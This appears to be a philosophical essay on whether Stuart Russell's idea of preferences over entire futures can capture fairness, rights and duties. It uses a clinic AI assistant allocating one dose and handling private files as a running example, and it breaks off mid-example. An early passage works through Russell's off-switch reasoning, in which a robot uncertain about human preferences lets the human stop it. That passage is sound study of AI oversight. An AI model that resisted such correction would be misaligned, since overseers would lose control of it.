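# Whether preferences over entire futures can absorb fairness, rights and duties

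## What does it mean to say that preferences range over entire futures?

Satisfying a person's preferences, in the sense used here, means making the world turn out as she wants, whether or not she benefits or notices. Someone who wants a forest to outlive her gets what she wants if the forest still stands after her death. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that AI systems should aim only to satisfy human preferences. Critics object that ethics also concerns fair treatment, rights and duties, and that a machine built to satisfy preferences will neglect them. One reply is that if people can have preferences about the entire course of events, including who did what to whom and by which procedure, then a concern for fairness or rights is one more preference that the machine has to take into account along with the rest.

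Russell's proposal is a reaction against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People rarely write down everything that matters to them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gives the example of someone who asks for coffee. She does not want it if getting it would mean a killing, an empty bank account or a 300-mile walk across the desert. Her request is a small, local part of a much larger structure of preferences, and the machine should serve the whole structure.

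*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) proposes three principles to replace the standard model. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell intends these principles as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for machines to follow. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) counts inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures as evidence of preferences, as well as ordinary choices.

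### The assistance game, and a clinic with one dose

The assistance game is the mathematical form of these principles. Its simplest version has two players, a human and a robot. The human knows how much she values each outcome. The robot does not, although its job is to maximize that value. It starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises these probabilities as they interact. The human may also act in order to teach the robot what she wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell compares the arrangement to that between an employer and an employee, except that the robot has no interests of its own.

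Suppose an AI assistant at a clinic has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ana and Ben, who need it equally. The assistant can give the dose to Ana, give it to Ben, or toss a coin and treat the winner. Among the bystanders, a nurse thinks that only a coin toss treats the two as equals. A doctor does not mind which option the assistant chooses, as long as somebody gets the dose. A visitor would like Ben to go without the dose because of where his family comes from.

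Suppose for now that only the clinic's director counts, and that the assistant is about to give the dose to Ana because her room is nearer. The assistant thinks the director is equally likely to welcome the time saved, which would be worth 10 to her, or to object to choosing on that basis, which would be worth −20. If she stops the assistant and decides for herself, the outcome is worth 0. If the assistant goes ahead without telling her, the expected worth is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5. If it announces its plan and leaves her free to stop it, she will allow it in the first case and stop it in the second, so the expected worth is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

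These invented numbers illustrate why, as Russell reports, a robot that is uncertain about human preferences has no incentive to resist being switched off and often has an incentive to allow it. The calculation assumes that the director knows what she prefers and acts on it, which real directors do not always do. More important for the present question, the assistant was uncertain about the director's attitude to a way of choosing, and Russell's description of the game does not limit the human's preferences to who gets well.

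### Lotteries, utility functions and complete futures

Preferences in this theory compare lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible futures, each with a probability. The coin toss at the clinic is a lottery with one half on a future in which Ana receives the dose and one half on a future in which Ben does. Giving the dose straight to Ana is a lottery too, since nobody can be certain that the medicine will work. A utility function assigns a number *u* to each future in such a way that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected number is higher. For a lottery *L* over futures *f*₁ to *f*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the expected number is

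*U*(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*f*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*f*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*f*ₙ).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms has such a function. One axiom, transitivity, requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, monotonicity, requires that a person prefers the lottery more likely to yield the better prize when two lotteries have the same two prizes.

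An example in *Human Compatible* shows where utility numbers come from. One bet pays ten million dollars for certain. The other has a 1 per cent chance of paying $1,000,000,100, so its expected payment is one dollar higher. Most people would still take the certain ten million. Russell asked his graduate students how probable the billion would have to be before they chose it over the ten million, and they said around 50 per cent. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning the billion has a utility of 1, a student who is indifferent between ten million for certain and a 50 per cent chance of the billion gives the ten million a utility of 0.5. On the same scale, the bet with a 1 per cent chance has a utility of about 0.01.

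The utilities are derived from the preferences. They do not measure pleasure or profit, and the theory gives selfish preferences no special status. Russell points out that a person can rationally choose a life of self-denial and wish only to reduce the suffering of others.

In the 2019 book, Russell allows preferences about anything at all, including "entire future lives and the lives of others". He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life she might lead, and claims that she could say which she preferred or that she was indifferent. Preferences in this sense are "all-encompassing; they cover everything you might care about", however far into the future. Russell is more exact in the later essay, where he describes our objectives as our "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". The prizes in these lotteries are complete, or entire, futures,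 each of which is a whole course of events.

The two formulations differ slightly. The films show a life as the person living it would experience it, while a complete future also includes what happens behind her back or after her death. If the assistant picks Ana itself and then tells everyone that it tossed a coin, the nurse who wanted a coin toss has the same experiences as if a real toss had picked Ana, so her film is the same. But the complete futures differ, and she is in the one she ranks lower. Elsewhere in the book, Russell extends a person's preferences to the lives of her grandchildren and of strangers not yet born, so he also uses the wider reading, and the reply to the critics depends on it.

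Russell treats entire futures as the objects of preference because ordinary choices leave too much out. When a careers adviser asks a school-leaver to choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner, the school-leaver may not know whether she would mind coal dust more than book dust. She cannot predict what she would make of either career or how long the local mine will stay open. Her answer is evidence of her preferences, but it does not settle what they are. The nurse at the clinic faces a moral version of this difficulty, because she cannot sensibly say whether she wants Ana to have the dose until she hears how Ana was chosen.

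The worth of a future also need not be the total of the worth of its moments. Russell imagines a woman, Harriet, who must choose between two sequences of pleasure, one of 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and one of 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40, yet she may prefer the second without violating any theorem. Adding up moments relies on a further assumption, stationarity, under which a preference between two futures that begin with the same event stays the same once that event is over. Russell denies that rational agents have to satisfy it. An agent can therefore value patterns across time, such as someone making a promise in one year and keeping it in another.

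### Tasioulas's objection

Russell chose the word "preferences" over "values" because it seemed to him freer of preconceptions about morality. He wants machines to learn which life each person would prefer, rather than to have ethics installed in them. Moral convictions therefore reach the machine, if at all, as facts about what people prefer.

The philosopher John Tasioulas thinks this is fundamentally mistaken. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he reads Russell as a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that fulfils human preferences to the greatest total extent. He argues that such a view threatens important rights. Rights limit what others may do to a person, and adding up preferences does not by itself set any such limit. If enough bloodthirsty Romans want to watch Christians being thrown to the lions, the sum of their preferences can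 outweigh the wish of a few Christians to stay alive.

Tasioulas also doubts that preferences deserve the authority Russell's theory gives them. Many reflect racism or sexism. Others rest on false or incomplete information, or are adaptations to oppressive circumstances. In the clinic, the visitor's dislike of Ben's family would count in favour of Ana. If Ben has been put last all his life, he may sincerely say that he does not mind. Tasioulas thinks a large part of ethics is reflecting on what our preferences ought to be, so our existing preferences cannot settle what has value.

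People also care about procedures. Tasioulas compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. With a diagnosis, people mostly want accuracy, and it hardly matters whether software or a doctor provides it. A sentence from a robot judge is different, even if the robot is less biased and more consistent than a human judge. He suggests that something is lost when the judge has no share in human solidarity and people can't hold it accountable as they could a fellow citizen. The assistant's choice in the clinic is more like the sentence than the diagnosis in one respect. Ana and Ben need the dose equally, so there is no more accurate answer to find, and the assistant can now act rightly or wrongly mostly in how it chooses.

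Tasioulas's critique also bears on the formal theory, because he holds that values are often incommensurable. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, yet there may be no single best profession for her, only several options that are no worse than one another. If preferences are like values in this respect, a person who has watched both of Russell's films may be unable to rank them and still deny that she is indifferent. Russell's test does not allow for that answer. He claims only that adults have roughly consistent preferences over future lives, but that qualification allows for some contradictions, and being unable to rank two lives is not a contradiction.

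The appeal to entire futures works best for procedures. Tasioulas groups the satisfaction of preferences with pleasure, as an end state that someone could reach passively, for example if a government put a happiness drug in the water supply. On Russell's definition, this is wrong about preferences, even if it is a fair objection to pleasure. A woman who wants to find her own way through life does not get what she wants from the drug, however content it leaves her, because how she comes to be content is part of the future she ranks. The example of the lions is much harder to answer this way, because the spectators' preferences are also about entire futures.

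### The reply in premises

The entire-futures reply, as this argument may be called, runs as follows.

1. A person's preferences rank entire futures, and lotteries over them.
2. An entire future includes the acts that people perform, the procedures they follow and what happens to everybody else.
3. So a person can prefer one future to another because of an act, a procedure or someone else's fate, even if her own life goes equally well in both.
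4. People who care about fairness, rights and duties have preferences of this kind.
5. A machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences must take account of all of them, including these.
6. Therefore a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences does not neglect fairness, rights and duties.

Part of this argument is Russell's own. The first premise is his definition, the second spells out the word "complete", and the fifth applies his first principle. He comes close to the third when he writes that human preferences can and do include the well-being of other people and of animals. But he doesn't draw the general conclusion about fairness, rights and duties in chapters 7 and 9 of *Human Compatible*, where he explains his principles and then discusses the difficulties that real people pose for them. The fourth premise and the conclusion are a reconstruction based on his work.

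The best model for the entire-futures reply is an argument Russell makes about autonomy in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. Responding to the worry that his approach will eliminate human autonomy, he says that his first principle already protects it, because in the long run people do not want to be enfeebled or to depend too heavily on machines. A properly designed machine would therefore sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as a parent does with a child. Russell reasons that the machine will respect autonomy because people want it, even though his proposal appears to leave it out. The entire-futures reply makes the same argument about fairness.

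Russell argues differently about moral rules in *Human Compatible*, however. He gives some weight to people who believe strongly in a rule, because they will be unhappy if someone breaks it. He allows that Bob, who ends up with less than Alice merely because he is nicer, might resent the result, in which case the model needs an extra term for resentment. He says a robot should not pick Harriet up and set her on the summit of Everest, because she would lose the challenge and the exultation of climbing it. He also says a utilitarian would not let surgeons take a living person's organs to save five others, because the policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone.

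These considerations are real, but they concern only how people feel or how safe they are. In the earlier example, the assistant secretly chooses Ana and claims to have tossed a coin. If nobody discovers the lie, nobody is unhappy, resentful or less secure, and a machine that looked only for such effects would find no harm. On the entire-futures reply, the nurse has lost something, because she wanted a real toss. In this respect the reconstruction is stronger than the arguments Russell gives in the book, and it would be unfair to judge the idea by those arguments.

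Russell also protects rights in another way, which is hard to reconcile with the reply. *Human-Compatible AI* reports an exchange between him and the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, in which Russell argues that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically reflect the plurality of human values. He then considers someone whose deeply held religious belief requires killing you. He thinks we would say that your right to life trumps that belief every time, and that this puts an upper limit on the weight such beliefs can have. In his book, Russell similarly sides with the economist John Harsanyi, who would ignore sadistic preferences when adding up utilities. Both proposals restrict preferences before adding them up. One could read "we would say" as a report of what most people prefer, which would bring the right back inside the ranking, but capping a preference's weight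 is different from outweighing it with a contrary preference.

### Three claims inside the reply

The conclusion of the reply is vague at the word "neglect". Someone who accepts the argument might be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is that concerns for fairness, rights and duties can be represented as preferences over entire futures, which is a matter of logic and mathematics. The nurse ranks "Ana receives the dose after a fair toss" above "Ana receives the dose because the assistant picked her", and an entire future is detailed enough to include that difference. We need to check case by case whether every moral concern can be represented this easily, and whether it still can be once probabilities are involved. We also need to check the suspicion that a notion of preference broad enough to cover everything may have no content.

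A second claim is that people actually have such preferences, and strongly enough to affect what a machine does. No definition could show this. Russell himself writes of a Harriet who cares nothing for the preferences of others, and of a Roman society that held gladiatorial slaughter for public entertainment. If the machine gives weight to fairness only because the people it serves care about it, it will give fairness more weight on the nurse's shift than on the doctor's, since only the nurse has the preference. The defender can answer that the machine should count everyone's preferences, including those of people far away who have opinions about how clinics ought to behave. That makes the result more stable, provided that enough of those people care strongly enough.

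Critics dispute the last claim, that a machine gives fairness, rights and duties their due by satisfying these preferences. It does not follow from the other two. A machine might represent the nurse's preference perfectly, count it at its proper strength, and still give the dose to Ana because the visitor's wish to see Ben lose was stronger than the nurse's wish for a toss. It would have included fairness in its reckoning and still treated Ben unfairly. Russell lists both issues raised by this case, the preferences of evil individuals and the comparison of one person's preferences with another's, among his open problems.

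Now suppose that there is also no nurse, the visitor wants Ben to lose, the doctor does not care, Ben has stopped expecting anything, and nobody elsewhere thinks about the matter. Giving the dose to Ana then goes against nobody's preference about how the assistant should choose. Anyone who agrees with Tasioulas will say that Ben had as good a claim to the dose as Ana did, whether or not anybody wanted the assistant to honour it. A defender of the reply has to either deny this or find a preference that the choice goes against, perhaps what Ben would want if he had not learned to expect so little.

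## Can a ranking of entire futures express a preference for fair procedures?

The nurse at the clinic wants the assistant to toss a coin to choose between Ana and Ben. According to the entire-futures reply, this is one more preference for the assistant to satisfy. But the reply works only if her preference fits the formula for expected utility, and an objection from 1967 appears to show that it does not.

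Suppose the nurse gives a value of 1 to Ana's getting the dose and also 1 to Ben's getting it, because they need it equally. A fair toss is then worth

½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1,

which is exactly what it is worth to hand the dose to Ana. The doctor can accept this. The nurse can't, and different numbers will not help her, because the average of two numbers is never greater than both of them.

Peter Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) uses a case of this kind against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, that society's ranking obeys them too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. With equal weights, the sum is the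 same whether Ana gets the dose, Ben gets it or a coin decides. Diamond was willing to accept the axioms for an individual, who may care only about how things end up, but he thought society also has an interest in how it chooses. This distinction between individuals and society doesn't help the entire-futures reply, because the nurse is an individual who cares about how the assistant chooses.

### The independence axiom

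Besides transitivity and monotonicity, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem relies on an axiom known as independence. Take any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability *p* above zero. The axiom requires that a person prefers A to B exactly when she prefers

*p*A + (1 − *p*)C to *p*B + (1 − *p*)C.

Under the independence axiom, if a nurse is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between a mixture that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, and one that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise. Let A be "Ben gets the dose", let B and C both be "Ana gets the dose", and let *p* be one half. The first mixture is then a coin toss between Ben and Ana, and the second gives Ana the dose for certain. Since the nurse is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between tossing the coin and picking Ana.

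Paul Samuelson defended independence in 1952 by arguing that a coin must land heads or tails, so whatever would have followed the other result never happens and should not affect the value of what does. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, reply with the case of a patient who dies because the hospital gave its only kidney to somebody else with an equal claim. Most of us find the situation less bad if we learn that the hospital held a fair lottery than if it just gave the kidney away. With the lottery, the patient had a real chance, meaning that he would have lived if some random event had gone differently.

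The conflict does not depend on the details of kidneys or clinics. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* formulates very weak notions of fairness in the distribution of chances and finds that even these are inconsistent with the axiom. Someone who wants to keep both the axiom and the nurse's preference therefore has to reconsider what counts as an outcome of the lotteries.

### A finer description

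The calculation treated "Ana gets the dose" as the same outcome whether she won a toss or the assistant picked her. If preferences range over entire futures, these are different outcomes, because only one of the futures includes a toss. The nurse can assign 1.1 to "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss", 1.1 to "Ben gets the dose after a fair toss", and 1 to either patient getting it by the assistant's choice. The toss is then worth ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 1.1 = 1.1, so she prefers it to having the assistant choose. This preference does not violate independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outcomes available without one.

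This is the standard reply to Diamond, and the philosopher John Broome gave it its best-known defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see "a core of truth" in it but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes. A loaded coin shows why this matters. A toss that gives Ana nine chances in ten is presumably better than no toss and worse than a fair one, so "after a toss" is too crude a label. The description has to include the odds. If *p* is Ana's chance of getting the dose, the nurse might value either patient's getting it at

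1 + 0.4 × *p*(1 − *p*).

When the assistant picks someone directly, *p* is 1 or 0 and the value is 1. A fair toss gives 1.1, and the loaded coin gives 1.036. The formula is only an illustration, but the repair it illustrates is odd because it makes a prize's worth depend on its probability. Ordinary expected utility keeps the two separate. A theorist who dropped independence and scored the chances directly could use the same formula. The finer description lets the nurse keep the axiom, but she can no longer use it to decide whether to toss a coin.

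One explanation of the bonus is that a chance is good in itself, so even the patient who loses the toss has received something of value. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a 50% chance of getting the kidney may be worth more than half as much as the kidney. Giving each patient a 50% chance is then worth more in total than giving one of them the kidney for certain, just as splitting a meal between two hungry people may do more good than giving it all to one.

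### The toss has to count afterwards

Suppose heads means Ana gets the dose, and the coin lands heads. Ben points out that the nurse prefers a toss to simply giving Ana the dose, which is what the assistant is about to do. This seems to imply that the assistant should toss again. The economist Mark Machina (1989) describes the same puzzle in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, using a mother with one treat and two children. She tosses a coin because she thinks it fairer, and the child who loses asks for another toss on the same grounds. The mother's natural answer is that the child has already had a chance.

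Her answer makes sense only if the past counts. Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that a second toss would not restore fairness. If the assistant tosses again whenever Ana wins the first time, Ana needs two heads in a row, so her overall chance is one quarter and Ben's is three quarters. On the formula above, a dose given at those odds is worth 1.075, less than the 1.1 from honouring the first result. If the assistant tossed again no matter who won, it would never give anyone the dose. Bradley and Stefánsson think their explanation is compatible with another, that Ana owns the dose once she has won it and Ben no longer has a claim.

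A ranking of entire futures can express a preference for fair procedures, because an entire future includes what has already happened. After the coin lands, the assistant is still choosing between whole courses of events, and in one of them it tossed a coin and then ignored the result. A machine that scored only what could still happen would not take the ignored toss into account.

The damage would be worse than one extra toss, because a machine that looks only ahead cannot use a coin to treat people fairly if a slightly more efficient option will be open to it after the toss. In a three-person case adapted from Bradley and Stefánsson, the assistant can give the full dose to a third patient, Cleo, or toss a coin between Ana and Ben, though preparing the dose for either of them wastes 5 per cent of it. It cannot include Cleo in the toss. A planner who wants to spread the chances more evenly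 may think the toss worth the waste. But after the toss, a machine that looks only ahead compares 0.95 for the winner with 1 for Cleo and gives the dose to Cleo. If it can predict this choice, it skips the toss. If the toss instead adds a bonus of 0.1 that lasts only as long as the assistant follows the result, giving the dose to the winner is worth 1.05 and giving it to Cleo is worth 1.

Decision theorists often defend independence by arguing that people who violate it defeat their own plans in choices with several stages. That argument does not apply to the nurse's assistant once the past is part of the outcome. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) objects more generally that the argument cannot show that someone's behaviour over time is irrational if she cares about the prospects themselves, and not merely as means to outcomes.

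The nurse also cares about timing, because if the assistant sees the coin land heads and then decides that heads means Ana, it has picked Ana. A fair chooser therefore has to avoid learning the result until it has decided what each side of the coin means. This is an unusual requirement for a machine, which normally does better with more information.

### Preferences about impossible options

Including the procedure in the outcome creates a problem that Broome himself noticed. He uses Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which an option assigns an outcome to each way the world might turn out. Savage's proof assumes that a person has preferences about every such assignment, even those no one could offer her. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption, because the possible assignments fill a table with no gaps.

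An option that assigns the outcome "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss that Ben could have won" to both heads and tails gives Ana the dose however the coin lands. Ben could not have won and the toss was not fair, contrary to the outcome's description. The nurse cannot have this option even in principle, yet the proof requires her to rank it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has the same problem, since it allows a lottery that gives any prize with any probability, including certainty.

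In the symmetrical case, this matters less in practice than one might fear. Suppose a toss carries a risk that the vial breaks and nobody gets the dose, an outcome worth 0. If the nurse would accept a risk of up to 1 in 11 to have a toss rather than see Ana picked at no risk, which is worth 1, then the toss is worth 1.1 to her, because ¹⁰⁄₁₁ × 1.1 = 1. She could really face this choice. But a fair toss always gives equal chances of "Ana after winning" and "Ben after winning", so such choices reveal only the average value of the two. Her choices would be the same if both outcomes were worth 1.1 or if the first were worth 1.3 and the second 0.9. To separate the two values, one would have to ask her about the impossible option.

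Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids this problem. In it, people attach desirabilities to propositions, such as "the assistant tosses a coin". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Nobody has to rank a fair toss that only Ana can win, because that cannot come true. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Counterfactual Desirability* that Broome's repair looks more promising in this setting. However, preferences generally determine probabilities and desirabilities less precisely in Jeffrey's theory, because different combinations of the two can fit the same preferences.

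### Which differences may count?

If the nurse may distinguish outcomes by whether there was a toss, someone else may distinguish them by whether the coin was silver or copper. With enough distinctions, a theorist could excuse any pattern of choice. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Where there is no good reason for a preference, people must be indifferent, under what he calls rational requirements of indifference. Outcomes with and without a toss count as different because unfairness is a reason to prefer one to the other, but outcomes that differ only in the coin's metal count as the same.

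The axioms apply only once the outcomes are fixed, so somebody must first decide which differences make two outcomes distinct. The visitor objects to where Ben's family comes from. Most of us would say that a family's origin is no reason to want someone to go without medicine, and a theorist who agreed would count the outcome as the same whether or not Ben had that background. The visitor might say that the nurse's coin is equally irrelevant, since it changes neither how many people get treated nor how sick they are. Counting the coin but not the family's origin as a difference between outcomes therefore requires a judgement about value.

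Adopting Broome's limit builds some ethics into the machine, which Russell wanted to avoid. If the designer rejects the limit, the ranking can include the nurse's preference, but it must then include the visitor's too, and may also include some preferences about coins. A designer who only needs to represent fairness can still take this second approach, which seems closer to Russell's own.

### What would have happened otherwise

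Bradley and Stefánsson have a further complaint about the repair. Labelling one outcome "fair" records the nurse's verdict without explaining what makes the outcome fair. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, they try to build the explanation into the theory by letting the desirability of what happens depend on what would have happened otherwise. An outcome becomes a pair, consisting of an actual course of events and what would have come about if, say, the coin had landed the other way. For the nurse, four such pairs matter:

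| The coin lands | Who gets the dose | Who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way | Value to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ana | Ben | 1.1 |
| Tails | Ben | Ana | 1.1 |
| Heads | Ana | Ana | 1 |
| Tails | Ben | Ben | 1 |

The nurse thinks it better that Ana gets the dose when Ben might have got it than when he never could have, and the word "fair" does not appear in any row. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that preferences like these satisfy all the axioms of Jeffrey's theory, although a person who has them cannot be maximising expected utility in the usual sense. They conclude that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility.

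The same device covers a puzzle unrelated to fairness. Maurice Allais noticed in the 1950s that many people would rather have a certain £2,400 than a draw in which 33 tickets in a hundred pay £2,500, 66 pay £2,400 and one pays nothing. If the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, the same people would rather have 33 tickets that pay £2,500 than 34 that pay £2,400. This violates independence, which requires them to ignore the 66 tickets because those tickets pay the same under both options in each choice. One explanation is regret, since ending up with nothing is worse when you could have had the money for certain. Broome needs to add regret to the outcomes in this case and fairness in Diamond's, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson cover both cases by adding only what would have happened.

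Their theory raises a question about the second premise of the entire-futures reply, which lists only acts, procedures and fates that actually happen. The nurse also cares that Ben would have got the dose if the coin had landed tails. Stefánsson (2016) argues in *Desirability of Conditionals* that the desirability of a claim about what would have happened cannot be reduced to the desirability of facts. If he is right, a ranking of futures based only on the events in them could leave out what the nurse values.

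I think the reply can survive this in the clinic, with one adjustment.

The assistant's rule, "heads for Ana, tails for Ben", and the balance of the coin are both facts about the actual future. Together they determine that Ben would have got the dose if the coin had landed tails. The description of the future has to include both facts, even though the nurse cares about them only because they determine this.

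Relying on such claims has its own difficulties. In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hajek disputes a view he attributes to Bradley and Stefánsson, among others, that there is always a fact about what would have happened. On this view, there is an exact number of heads I would get if I tossed a coin a thousand times. The nurse needs to know only who would have got the dose if her coin had come up tails, not how an untossed coin would have landed. She can work that out from the rule a reliable assistant follows.

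### The last apple

Options that nobody takes can matter even when no chance is involved. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the fruit basket but, out of politeness, takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her choice between having that apple and having nothing depends on whether there is another apple she does not take. Sen calls this menu dependence.

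If the outcomes are just "she has the apple" and "she has nothing", no single ranking fits both choices, because she prefers having nothing in one and having the apple in the other. Her choices violate the principle that adding an option should not reverse a person's preference between two others. This principle is more basic than the axiom of independence, which doesn't apply here because there are no lotteries. A single ranking is again possible if the outcomes are described more finely, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes. She then ranks taking one of two apples first, having nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

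The nurse's preferences have the same feature. If the clinic had two doses, she would see nothing wrong with giving one to Ana without a toss. She also wouldn't blame an assistant that had no time for a lottery. Simply picking Ana has a value of 1 because a toss was available and the assistant didn't use it. A description detailed enough to capture fairness therefore includes what else the assistant could have done.

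### Fairness at an exchange rate

Diamond's objection does not refute the first and weakest claim in the reply. A ranking of entire futures can put a fair toss above picking Ana if the futures include the procedure, the odds and the alternatives, and if the theory does not require preferences about impossible tosses. Russell's definition, which uses lotteries over complete futures, easily meets the first condition. The second needs a theory closer to Jeffrey's than to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

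Giving fairness a number also means that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose Ana would benefit a little more than Ben, so that giving her the dose is worth 1 + *d* and giving it to him is still worth 1. If the bonus for fairness stays at 0.1, a fair toss is worth 1 + *d*/2 + 0.1, so the nurse prefers the toss only while *d* is below 0.2. Above that, she would have the assistant give Ana the dose without a toss. This may be what she thinks about a lottery between patients, since her case for a toss was that their claims were equal, and that case weakens as the claims become less equal.

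## Can a ranking of entire futures match what rights and duties require?

The nurse may accept that a large enough benefit outweighs a fair coin toss. Rights and duties often seem stricter. If she has promised Ben to keep his medical file private, many people think she must do so even if showing it to someone would do slightly more good or would stop several other people from breaking similar promises. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a ranking of outcomes can reproduce such verdicts. Consequentialists hold that an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome. Consequentializing another moral theory means restating it in that form while keeping its verdicts on acts.

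### Restating a duty as a ranking

In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), the philosopher Douglas Portmore explains how to build a ranking of outcomes that matches a moral theory. Any factor the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right or wrong also counts in ranking the outcomes. Applying this method to Ben's file takes four steps.

1. List the acts open to the nurse and note which of them the theory permits.
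2. Describe the outcome of each act so that it includes the act itself, as in "the nurse shows Ben's file to a stranger".
3. Rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative.
4. Tell the nurse to choose an act whose outcome no other available outcome outranks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the theory that acts are right when they accord with God's will, which is that we keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks an outcome in which someone keeps all the commandments above one in which she breaks any. Both theories forbid lying and murder, but for different reasons.

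The second step matches the second premise of the entire-futures reply. Utilitarians have tended to count only what an act causes as its outcome, but philosophers now usually include everything that would be true if someone performed the act. An outcome in this broader sense is very nearly an entire future as Russell defines it.

Portmore thinks every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it, in every possible world, about which acts are required, permitted, forbidden or beyond the call of duty. Sachs (2008) quotes this "deontic equivalence thesis" in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* James Dreier defends almost the same claim, and Jennie Louise writes of a "consequentialist umbrella" that can cover supposed rivals. If they are right, a nurse who accepts any plausible moral theory could rank futures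 so that bringing about the top one never requires her to do something the theory forbids. The ranking might still not explain her duty.

### Stopping five breaches with one

Suppose a journalist has bribed five clerks at other clinics, and each will send him a patient's private file tonight. He offers to call the clerks off if the nurse gives him Ben's file. All six patients have the same right to privacy and would suffer equally from losing it.

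If every breach counts −1, handing over Ben's file scores −1 and refusing scores −5, so handing it over ranks higher. In 1974, Robert Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights", because it treats violations of rights as utilitarians treat unhappiness, as something to minimise. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) contrasts it with Nozick's own view that rights are side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. If Ben's right is a side constraint, the nurse may not hand over his file, whatever the clerks are about to do.

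A ranking can include rights and still get wrong what they require. Hurley argues in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* that someone can agree that fewer violations would be better overall and still deny that she may commit one to reduce the total. This is a reply to the objection that anyone who is serious about rights should want people to respect them as much as possible. If a right is a limit on promoting the good, then adding violations to the list of bad things does not reproduce the limit.

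The usual remedy is to make the ranking relative to the agent. Suppose the nurse counts her own breach at −10 and anyone else's at −1. Handing over the file is now worth −10 and refusing is still worth −5, so she refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the rationale using the example of Abe, who could prevent two other people from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Abe has good reason to prefer that he keep his promise, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises, but a bystander has no good reason to prefer this.

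Duties to particular people have the same structure. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* points out that if all parents shared the aim of promoting parental care, a mother would have to neglect her own children whenever doing so increased total care. On the ordinary view, parents have different aims, because each parent's aim is to care for her own children.

This remedy is controversial in moral philosophy. Mark Schroeder has argued that we have no ordinary grasp of what it means for an outcome to be "better relative to" someone, as distinct from better overall or better for her. The entire-futures reply doesn't need this notion, because a preference already belongs to somebody. The nurse can care more about keeping her own promises than about other people keeping theirs.

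### Her own later breaches

Giving extra weight to the nurse's own breaches is not enough to make her ranking match her duty if the breaches she could prevent are also hers. Suppose the journalist has some hold over her, and she knows that she will give in and send him five files on Tuesday unless she satisfies him by sending Ben's on Monday. If each breach counts as −10, the five on Tuesday total −50, so her ranking favours betraying Ben.

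Someone who regards Ben's right as a constraint may well think it also protects him from being used to reduce the nurse's own breaches. To match that verdict, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the agent. On Monday, the nurse might count a breach she commits that day at −100 and each of her breaches on other days at −10. Sending Ben's file is then worth −100 and waiting is worth −50, so she keeps the file private.

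On Tuesday, however, each breach she commits that day counts −100, so the future in which she sends five files is worth −500 and the one in which she sent Ben's on Monday is worth −10. Her ranking of the two futures has reversed, although neither future has changed. She has one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday, and Russell's definition does not specify which one the machine should satisfy.

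A single fixed ranking could reproduce her choice on Monday by counting each breach six times as heavily as a breach one day later. One breach on Monday would then be worse than five on Tuesday. But suppose she could prevent either one breach on Tuesday or five on Wednesday by choosing which cabinet to lock. Under the same weights, she would have to prevent the single breach, which nobody who cares about privacy would recommend.

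### When an assistant acts for her

Suppose the clinic's AI assistant can open the files, serves only the nurse and knows her ranking exactly. The journalist has bribed the five clerks again and makes his offer to the assistant. The nurse still scores a breach of her own at −10 and anyone else's at −1.

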